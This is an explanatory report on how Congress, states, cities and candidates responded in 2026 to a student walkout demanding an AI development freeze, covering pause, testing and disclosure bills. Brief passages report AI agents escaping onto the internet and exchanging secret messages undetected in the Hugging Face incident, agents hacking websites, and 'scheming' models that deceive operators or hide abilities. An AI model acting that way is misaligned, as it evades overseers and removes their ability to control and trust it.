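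A computing-power threshold is relatively easy to check, but it becomes less useful as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. The list of forbidden traits partly makes up for this because it applies regardless of how much computing power a developer used.

The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which amounts to a license. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. An advisory board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

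The pause has no maximum length. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary and the Senate would have to confirm one, and the staff would then have to write rules that companies might challenge in court. This could easily take years. The president would also have a good deal of control over the length of the pause, and could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

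Roll Call and the AP named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Some current AI company employees signed on in support of the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz told the AP that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

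### The bill and the Freeze AI Now demand

The bill specifies much of what the walkout's one-sentence demand leaves open. It would stop only work above the computing threshold or on systems with forbidden traits, so the small firm could carry on with its X-ray software. The companies it covers would have to stop the restricted work.

The protesters and the bill differ on who would decide that work can resume. Protesters wanted the public and Congress to set the rules. Under the bill, Congress's role would end with passage, and executive branch officials would write the rules that end the pause. The public would have no formal role beyond any consultation the department held. This might reasonably disappoint the protest group, which lists "a say" for ordinary Americans as its first goal.

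In other respects the bill goes further than the demand. The students did not call for a permanent ban, prison sentences or the destruction of existing systems. Their slogan does not mention foreign policy, but the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

Little in the bill's published summary deals with electric bills, water or entry-level jobs, which worried many people in the walkout coalition. Sanders had addressed some of these concerns in other bills. On March 25 he introduced S. 4214, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That end condition is closer to the walkout's demand than anything in S. 5493, because only a law would satisfy it. The moratorium itself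 is further from the demand, since it would not stop the training of new models.

Like the walkout page, the March bill relied on quotations from industry insiders. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote Elon Musk on robots replacing all jobs and Dario Amodei on the loss of entry-level office work. The accompanying release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause in January and Amodei's statement in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders was using the companies' conditional statements to argue for legislation six months before Amodei published his plan for pacing.

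In June, Sanders introduced a third bill that would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill resembles Irreplaceable's goal of "a stake" but would not directly slow development. All three bills predate the walkout, so they were not responses to it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and other safety bills

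The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a better claim to bipartisan support. The bill dates from 2025 and would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, the program is meant to give Congress empirical test data on which to base regulation.

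The department would have to launch the program within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testers would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign adversaries using AI as a weapon, and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives its operators or hides what it can do.

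The bill would require testing and severely penalize companies that refused, according to LegisTrack, another summary site. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also directs the government to consider stronger options, including national intervention, if AI approaches superintelligence. Companies could keep training larger models as long as they submitted them for testing. But if the tests went badly, supporters of a pause would have official evidence for one, which they lacked in September 2026.

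In mid-September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they argued in the letter, which Solender first reported. They cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and said industry-led evaluations were not enough. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He wanted to "put a little more process around it" so it would continue.

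The pause proposals were competing with many other bills. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The other main bills under discussion in September appear below, as described by Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Solender and Common Dreams.

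| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk. Federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years. | Continues, with more disclosure |
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Powerful models must have a switch that lets humans turn them off. The Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns. | Continues, though the government can shut down particular models |
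| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) | A federal standards agency publishes voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. | Continues |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | John Thune (R-S.D.) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) | Unpublished in mid-September. It builds on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability. | Unknown |

Of the bills with known contents, only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop AI development, and it is also the only one that would license companies afterward. As reported, none of the others relies mainly on liability, which would let injured people sue and leave companies to judge how careful to be. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, cited Trahan's disclosure bill as an example of the party's work on AI, even though one of the party's caucus chairs was sponsoring a pause.

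### Lawmakers' arguments over a pause

Sanders's case relied on the companies' own admissions that they were losing control of the technology. His office said that in the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The office also reminded Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that each had once promised to stop or pause if its technology outgrew its safeguards. In Sanders's view, none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

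On September 23, less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing, Sanders said that someone racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease up on the gas. The comparison captures his disagreement with Amodei well. Someone who thinks the danger is close will prefer to stop, while someone who thinks it is far off, or that competitors are about to overtake, may prefer to slow down gradually.

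Casar put more weight on ordinary regulation, complaining that the most advanced AI faced less of it than "the average food truck". He also said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. These points support inspections and licenses better than a pause. Cities inspect food trucks, but they do not usually ban them all until a health department is set up. To justify a pause, Casar also needs to argue that the next model could do irreversible damage before regulators are ready. Sanders made that argument when he compared the danger to Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

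House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said warnings that AI might wipe out humanity were overstated and that the companies could police themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters on September 15. His position leaves each company to decide for itself whether to slow down, but the companies said they could not slow down alone.

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, took a middle position. He rejected the idea that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to first work out how to regulate itself through a kind of Manhattan Project. Congress could then turn some of the results into law. This would let companies write the first draft of their own rules, which Sanders and Casar especially wanted to avoid.

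Johnson's main argument against a pause was that the United States would lose its edge over China. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he said. President Donald Trump made a similar argument at the United Nations on September 22, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

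Sanders told the AP that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, the United States could come to terms with China. He urged Trump to raise a ban on superintelligence with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also wanted an agreement, but on "basic inspections and safety standards".

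Reagan is an awkward precedent for the Sanders–Casar bill. His 1987 treaty with Gorbachev required both countries to give up missiles, and he did not dismantle the American ones before negotiating. Under the bill, the American pause would begin on enactment regardless of what China did, and the sponsors' summary describes no provision for lifting it if Beijing refused to negotiate. The sponsors could have addressed much of Johnson's objection by making the pause lapse after a year without a Chinese commitment.

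Sanders found surprising agreement with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, when both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington on September 15. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that they agreed that AI is dangerous if left unchecked and that the government is moving too slowly. Axios noted that both already opposed data centers. These shared views fall short of agreement on a new cabinet department or a 20-year prison sentence. Bannon also had no vote in Congress, and no Republican member had publicly joined the Sanders–Casar bill when its sponsors unveiled it.

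### Why no bill reached a vote

Republicans controlled both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Sanders–Casar bill was in effect a messaging bill, introduced to state a position with no expectation that the sitting Congress would pass it. Cappelletti thought it faced long odds and treated it mainly as a sign of where progressives stood before the midterms and the 2028 presidential race. But the more modest bills did not get a vote either, so the pause proposal's ambition can't fully explain why it didn't get one.

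Disagreement among senators was one obstacle to AI legislation. Majority Leader Thune said on September 15 that his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would gain traction. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was working on a possible committee session on AI bills and wondered whether the parties could agree. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal one. The Frontier Act's three-year limit on state laws also put off some safety advocates and Democrats. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote and noted how little time was left. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch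 that day, a week after Coxon's resignation.

Trump made it harder for Republicans to vote even for the Hawley–Blumenthal tests by dismissing further guardrails as unnecessary. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. At the United Nations eight days later, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

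CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported in September that House Democrats had asked to delay the recess so that Congress could deal with AI. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before leaving. Its recess was to last six weeks and end after Election Day, November 3, so the House would have left in late September or the first days of October. The Senate began its last week in session before the election on September 28, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), so it was due to leave around October 2. The only measure that seemed to have any chance of passing that week was a fairly weak one on the electricity costs of AI.

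On October 4, sixteen days before the walkout and with Congress away, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. This was a change of tone from the "hoax" post three weeks earlier, but creating the task force did not pause AI development.

On that calendar, neither chamber could have held a floor vote on October 20 or in the next two weeks. Members could still make statements, sign letters or attend rallies, and many were at home campaigning, close to the campuses where students were walking out.

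## Responses from Congress, the White House and AI companies in the two weeks after the walkout

Searches for news of the walkout found no direct response from a member of Congress, the White House or an AI company in the two weeks between the walkout and Election Day, November 3, whether to endorse the freeze, reject it or decline to comment. The searches did not cover lawmakers' press pages, company websites or White House statements, so they could have missed a response. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders or Representative Greg Casar could have posted a sentence of support that no newspaper reported, or OpenAI could have commented to a local newsroom.

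### Local coverage and missing questions

The only coverage found was local, with no reports on the day's events from national newspapers, wire services or television networks. KQED reported from San Francisco, News 12 reported from the New York suburbs, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a western Massachusetts newspaper, covered the rally in Boston. Boston 25 News and the public broadcaster GBH ran previews.

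Officials often comment only when a reporter asks. A reporter who covers Congress would probably have called a few offices for reaction, while a local reporter writing a short story talks to the protesters. News 12 cited three students but no official or company. One of the students, Fordham freshman Quincy Aust, described AI as dangerous and unregulated. On the same day, the station covered the tight race for Representative Mike Lawler's seat in the Hudson Valley. Lawler, a Republican, was a lead sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act and would have been an obvious person to ask about an AI freeze.

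Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable, led the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Sam Altman had already backed a federal framework in September, so OpenAI could have agreed with the protesters' call for federal rules without promising to stop anything.

The Boston rally had the most prominent speaker identified so far. Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers union, stood among students on the State House steps and said that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors", according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026). Bach holds no public office and spoke as a protester, so his speech was not an official response to the protest. It may still have helped Irreplaceable, which had not planned to bring teachers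 into its coalition until 2027. It is unclear whether any member of Congress attended.

The Boston protesters wanted the government to freeze frontier AI, a narrower demand than the national slogan. A member of Congress could have endorsed it without having to explain what would happen to ordinary software. It was also closer to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause applies only above a threshold of computing power.

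### Protests and official actions that are easy to confuse with a response

On Tuesday, October 27, a week after the national walkout, students across New Mexico walked out of class. Hendricks (2026) reported that day in *Power down* that students from the University of New Mexico rallied on campus in Albuquerque, then marched with other residents to the downtown office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat. One sign outside the office read "Heinrich is a sellout".

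Someone searching for a senator's reaction to an AI walkout in late October could easily find the New Mexico students' protest and mistake it for part of Freeze AI Now. The two had similar tactics and probably shared some sympathizers. But the students wanted lawmakers to stop fast-tracking AI data centers, which they said would drain the state's water, power and land, so a reply from Heinrich would not necessarily have addressed a freeze on AI development. Nor would a response to the San Diego State protest over the OpenAI contract, even though the signs there reflected a wide range of concerns about AI, according to Hyson.

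The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and demands for testimony from AI executives may not have been a response to the protesters. The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can investigate whether a company deceived or harmed its customers, which is a separate question from whether the country should stop developing AI. Investigations also take preparation, so a demand for testimony soon after the walkout would be poor evidence that the walkout caused it.

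Lawmakers' earlier positions can cause similar confusion, especially when people quote them without a date. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's press release *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) sounds like a reply to a rally in Boston because she represents a Massachusetts district, but she issued it on September 16, almost five weeks before the rally. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported House Democrats' request to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. That request also dates from September, and it was not necessarily a call for a pause.

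The White House also had a position on AI before the walkout. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI in September, and *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that this was setting him up for a fight with both industry leaders and Congress. A similar remark in late October would not by itself have been a response to the walkout.

### Possible reasons for a thin response

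Small crowds probably best explain the lack of national attention. Boston seemed the most likely place for a big rally because organizers expected students from seven universities, but the Gazette counted only dozens of people. Counts from San Francisco and SUNY Purchase were also low. A congressional office that did hear about the walkout could reasonably have decided that few constituents expected a response.

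Crowd size explains the companies' behavior less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all declined to comment on the July march, which was several times larger than the October rally outside OpenAI. A bigger turnout in October might have led to more refusals to comment, which would at least have shown that reporters had asked, but it might not have led to an answer about the freeze.

The recess ruled out floor votes, but members of Congress could still post statements from anywhere, so it only partly explains how little they said. Its more important effect may have been to take lawmakers away from the reporters who work in the Capitol. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Josh Hawley had both discussed AI with reporters in September, when Congress was in session and the subject was dominating the news. In late October, members were spread across the country, and an aide would have had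 to decide that a student walkout was worth raising with them.

With the vote two weeks away, the election campaign could have pushed members of Congress either way. Candidates who already favored strict AI rules had good reason to be photographed with students, but those in close races had reason to avoid the word "freeze" because an opponent could say it meant surrendering to China. The campaign also filled the local news.

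Sanders and Casar had already given the protesters much of what they wanted by introducing their bill in September. They had good reason not to write another, but thanking the students would have taken little effort. Their press pages and social media accounts are therefore the best places to look for a response that the news coverage missed. Silence from them would be more surprising than silence from Johnson or Trump, who opposed a pause and had little to gain by publicizing a small protest in favor of one.

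The walkout's demand was also addressed to Congress as a whole rather than to a particular official, and the two best-documented rallies took place outside a company and a state legislature. Adame (2026), in *‘It’s a black box’*, the GBH preview, described the day as an effort to raise awareness of the risks to the community, people's lives and their jobs. A protest can succeed at that without getting a reply. The New Mexico students went to Heinrich's office, which made it harder for him to ignore them. However, even a named recipient may not reply, and no public answer to Sanders's August letter to three AI companies has turned up either.

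## Responses from state and city officials

Searches of local and national news found no governor, attorney general, state legislator, mayor or council member who spoke at the October 20 walkout, or who endorsed, criticized or answered it. This finding is most reliable for Massachusetts, California and New York, where reporters covered the rallies. The searches found no accounts of rallies in Michigan, Maryland or the other states with walkout sites. They could also have missed officials' social media posts or remarks to campus newspapers.

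The Athol Daily News, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that the organizers counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states, so most governors had at least one in their own state to respond to.

### Massachusetts

The Boston rally was the most likely to draw an official response because the protesters stood on the steps of the State House, where the legislature meets. The State House News Service, which covers state government full time, sent a reporter, Ella Adams, and local newspapers ran the story. But in election years the legislature normally ends its formal sessions on July 31, so many members were probably in their districts.

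The main speaker, the teachers' union president Matt Bach, told the crowd that "we need to go beyond guidelines and guardrails". Bach was talking about AI in schools, but Massachusetts politicians had been proposing guardrails. On September 14, Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, called for federal regulation of AI, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). Moberg's *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (2026) reported on October 2 that State Senator Barry Finegold also thought regulation should be a federal priority, but wanted states to add safeguards while supporting innovation. Finegold was speaking at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop.

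Both are earlier positions, and neither politician was calling for a halt.

### California and New York

In California, no response turned up from Governor Gavin Newsom, San Francisco's mayor or Scott Wiener, the state senator who represents the city and wrote California's main law on frontier AI. No response to the walkout turned up from New York Governor Kathy Hochul or New York City's leaders either, though state and city authorities had already begun to address some of the students' concerns. News 12 reported in August that Hochul had launched feedback sessions for workers affected by AI, and in September that New York City schools had banned students from using generative AI through eighth grade. The sessions relate to Ryan Dolinsky's fear for entry-level jobs and the ban to Zoe Marks's complaint about reading and writing, but neither measure slows the development of new models.

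Five sponsors of state AI safety laws had already gone much further. On September 3, they asked the leading laboratories to slow down together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. It asked for the framework immediately, and for the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems. The signatories were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Wiener.

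The statement came out nine days before Dario Amodei's essay on pacing and on the same day that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill, so it was not a response to any of the October protests. It was a request to companies, with no penalty for refusing, but it is the closest state officials came to supporting the protesters' aim. The five had just passed three of the country's strongest AI safety laws, but they nevertheless described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They did not regard pacing as a substitute for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

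### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) that December, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble the California law more closely. Both laws put their main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. That computing threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders–Casar pause.

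| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish | A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | A similar framework and reports |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
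| Who receives the reports | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company has to explain how it will assess these risks and what it will do about them, but it does not need the state to approve its plan before training begins. A developer can therefore comply while training a larger model every few months. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. Only the California law was in force when the students walked out.

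SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so a developer could be fined for ignoring a commitment in it to stop training when a model shows a certain dangerous ability. But the company writes the framework and can remove the commitment, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a commitment to pause, as the organizers of the March protest accused Anthropic of doing.

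New York came closer to a ban before the governor amended its bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law omits that rule. The prohibition would have covered only deployment, so a company could still have finished training a model and used it internally to develop the next one.

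### What a state could do about the demand

News searches turned up no state bill or resolution from 2026 that would pause AI development itself. Legislators file thousands of bills that no newspaper mentions, so ruling one out would require searching the records of all 50 legislatures.

A state could try to impose a freeze by prohibiting training above some threshold of computing power within its borders. California seems the obvious place because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there, but those companies can train models in data centers elsewhere and direct the work from San Francisco. Their researchers can also move. A California ban would probably drive away a good deal of business before it kept any model from being trained.

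The other way would be to ban the sale of newly trained frontier models to the state's residents, wherever the models were trained. This has some legal precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. If a state as big as California passed a similar AI law, companies would lose a large market for their new models. But a company could still train the model, sell it in the other 49 states and use it for its own research. People who fear extinction worry at least as much about what happens inside the laboratories as about what customers can buy.

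State attorneys general have an unusual source of influence over OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, it needed Delaware and California not to object, because both states supervised its nonprofit parent. Under the terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee is part of OpenAI, not the state, and its power concerns releases, but Delaware could presumably object if OpenAI weakened the committee. No other state power described here gives a state as much influence over a company's decisions about a particular model.

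The easiest step for state and city officials would be to pass a resolution asking Congress for a freeze. It would not be binding, but it would suit a demand addressed mainly to Congress and put individual legislators on record. Many city councils and several state legislatures passed resolutions for the nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. Irreplaceable could seek such resolutions well before its planned push for federal legislation in 2029.

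### The New York City Council hearing

On October 5, fifteen days before the walkout, the New York City Council questioned AI companies about the dangers of their technology. The whole council took part, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) calls rare. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reports the city's claim that no other city in the world had held such a hearing.

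*New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the council had invited Sam Altman and other company heads. The companies sent less senior people instead. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the planned witnesses. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta picked policy executives. Three former insiders were also due to testify: Jacob Coxon (Anthropic), Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI).

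*'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all four companies agreed to appear under oath and that the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceXAI responded, but the office of Council Speaker Julie Menin did not expect it to send anyone. *Rally* (New York City DSA, 2026), a notice for a demonstration at the hearing from the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, claims that only Meta, of the four, had agreed without the threat of a subpoena. If so, the council's legal powers explain much of its success. Protesters had spent a year outside these companies' offices and received almost no replies.

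AI industry insiders warned the New York City Council about AI's dangers and called for greater oversight, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The council was already considering several AI bills. Menin told Gioino that she was not "in any way looking to stifle innovation", and the city wanted to be the AI capital of the world, a goal that is hard to combine with a freeze. In their notice, the socialists dismissed the bills as vague and urged the council to pass older bills against harms that New Yorkers were already suffering. They were also skeptical of the "media firestorm" over AI that might kill everyone, the warning on which Irreplaceable had based its case for the walkout.

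No report of a council vote on the bills has turned up, nor any sign that they included a pause on development. A city would have even less power than a state to impose one. The hearing's clearest result was sworn testimony from the companies, which the council could use to draft legislation. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they wished, which might eventually matter more than the bills. The hearing ended before the walkout, so at most it helped make AI a familiar subject by the time the students protested.

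### Data-center moratoriums

State and local officials have more power over buildings than over research, and some have used it to block data centers. This is the official action people are most likely to mistake for an AI freeze. *AI & Tech Brief* reported in July that Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had called in June for a freeze on data-center construction (Guggenheim, 2026). The idea had belonged to the party's left but was becoming mainstream, though moderates such as Josh Gottheimer, also of New Jersey, wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China.

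In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped the approval of new data centers using 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and the veto stood. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in August 2025, after residents objected to a large one planned near the city's water supply. The developer withdrew its application before the council voted.

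These measures address the complaint on the "Water For People, Not Data Centers" sign outside OpenAI, but not the training of new models. LD 307 would also have left companies free to build in New Hampshire. A freeze on AI development would still let companies build data centers to run existing models or store people's photographs.

Moratoriums could slow AI development indirectly, because training the next generation of models takes more computing power, which requires more data centers and electricity. But most of the states where companies want to build would have to act at about the same time. A moratorium in a single state mostly moves construction elsewhere, and companies can make better use of the chips they already have in the meantime.

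### The attorneys general's suit against OpenAI

On October 14, six days before the walkout, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, an October article in Tech Policy Press, reports that the suits accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

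The timing of the suit was coincidental. The attorneys general must have begun preparing it well before October 14, and nothing connects it with the protesters' plans. The suit and the San Francisco rally both targeted OpenAI and probably appealed to many of the same people. But a suit over how a company described and designed its product normally ends in a penalty, a settlement or an order to change the product. Even if OpenAI lost on every claim and put much stricter limits on teenagers' accounts, it could continue training its next model without interruption.

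### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Protesters wanted governments to do more about AI, while state legislators were fighting to keep the powers they already had. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order* (2025), from Senator Mike Moore's office. It also directed federal agencies to identify "burdensome" state laws and withhold money, including funds for rural broadband, from states that would not drop them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still had to win in court, persuade states to give in, or get Congress to pass a statute.

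In March 2026, shortly before the San Francisco protest march, the White House released a legislative framework for Congress to nationalize AI policy, according to ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, hoped to pair a narrow override of state laws with online safety rules for children. By mid-July, talks seemed to have stalled because the House had passed a different set of children's safety bills, Guggenheim reported. Many senior Democrats preferred to wait for the next Congress, in which they expected to control the House.

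The proposal that matters most for a freeze came from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under her plan, federal law would govern the development of AI models, and states would keep authority over how people use and deploy them, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). States could still act against discrimination, deception and harm to consumers, so suits like the one against OpenAI could presumably continue. A data-center moratorium might well survive too, because it concerns land and electricity. But states could not pause training, because that would regulate development.

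On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the override of state AI laws from Trahan's plan. The partisan split was far more even than any pause proposal had achieved. In Massachusetts, State Senator Michael Moore warned Trahan that a federal framework could gut the state's consumer protections. The Frontier Act, the version Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting in September, limited the override to three years, and Congress left for the election without passing it. On October 20, no general federal statute overrode state AI laws, and SB 53 remained in force. A state legislature could still attempt a freeze, although it could expect the administration to sue.

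## The freeze demand in the midterm campaign

A pause on AI development became an issue between candidates in very few places before November 3. The clearest case was Michigan, where Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, promised a pause in writing a week before the October 20 walkout. Searches of news coverage and campaign pages found no candidate for Congress or governor who mentioned the walkout, no television advertisement about a pause and no candidate questionnaire with a question about one. The searches could easily have missed local voter guides and small campaigns.

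Data centers were a much bigger subject in the campaign than the freeze demand. By early October they featured prominently in major races, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

### Michigan's Senate race

El-Sayed gradually came to support the pause. In June, while his rivals in the Democratic primary were proposing guardrails, he called for public ownership of part of the AI industry (Gibbons, 2026). His platform would have given the American people half the equity in frontier AI companies and given democratically appointed members a majority on their boards. It would also have banned some uses of AI, such as denying medical care or firing weapons autonomously. These measures would have changed who profited from AI and who made the decisions, but they would still have let the companies train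 new models.

By September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, El-Sayed was backing a pause in AI development to make sure that "the pace of development isn't outpacing the pace of risk" (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). The next day, more than five weeks before the walkout, he held a town hall with Michigan State University students and said students wanted restrictions on AI's existential risk (Roth, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*, 2026).

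In Avachat's *AI Under Control* (2026), the detailed version of El-Sayed's proposal appeared on his campaign website on October 13 under the heading "Pause Frontier AI Now". He proposed to freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems until there were real safety rules and a way to enforce them. Independent scientists would have to certify safety before the pause ended, and new AI data centers would have to wait too. He also wanted to permanently ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces the next AI.

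El-Sayed described the plan as building on the Sanders–Casar bill and going further. It does add scientists who could prolong the pause, which under the bill would end when the rules were ready. But the platform is inconsistent about when the pause would end, because elsewhere it calls for a halt until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated". No regulator has eliminated all risks from cars or medicines, so a pause on those terms might never end.

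El-Sayed's platform is close to the walkout's demand and also uses the word "freeze", and Irreplaceable was already recruiting when it came out. The platform still counts as an earlier position, because El-Sayed had begun supporting a pause a month before, citing the Hugging Face attack, other security breaches and whistleblowers' warnings.

According to the same platform, his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering" and had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that stood to gain from the AI boom. AI came up in their early October debate, along with gas prices, tariffs, the Iran war and immigration, according to Fox 17's *Abdul El-Sayed and Mike Rogers spar in Michigan Senate debate*.

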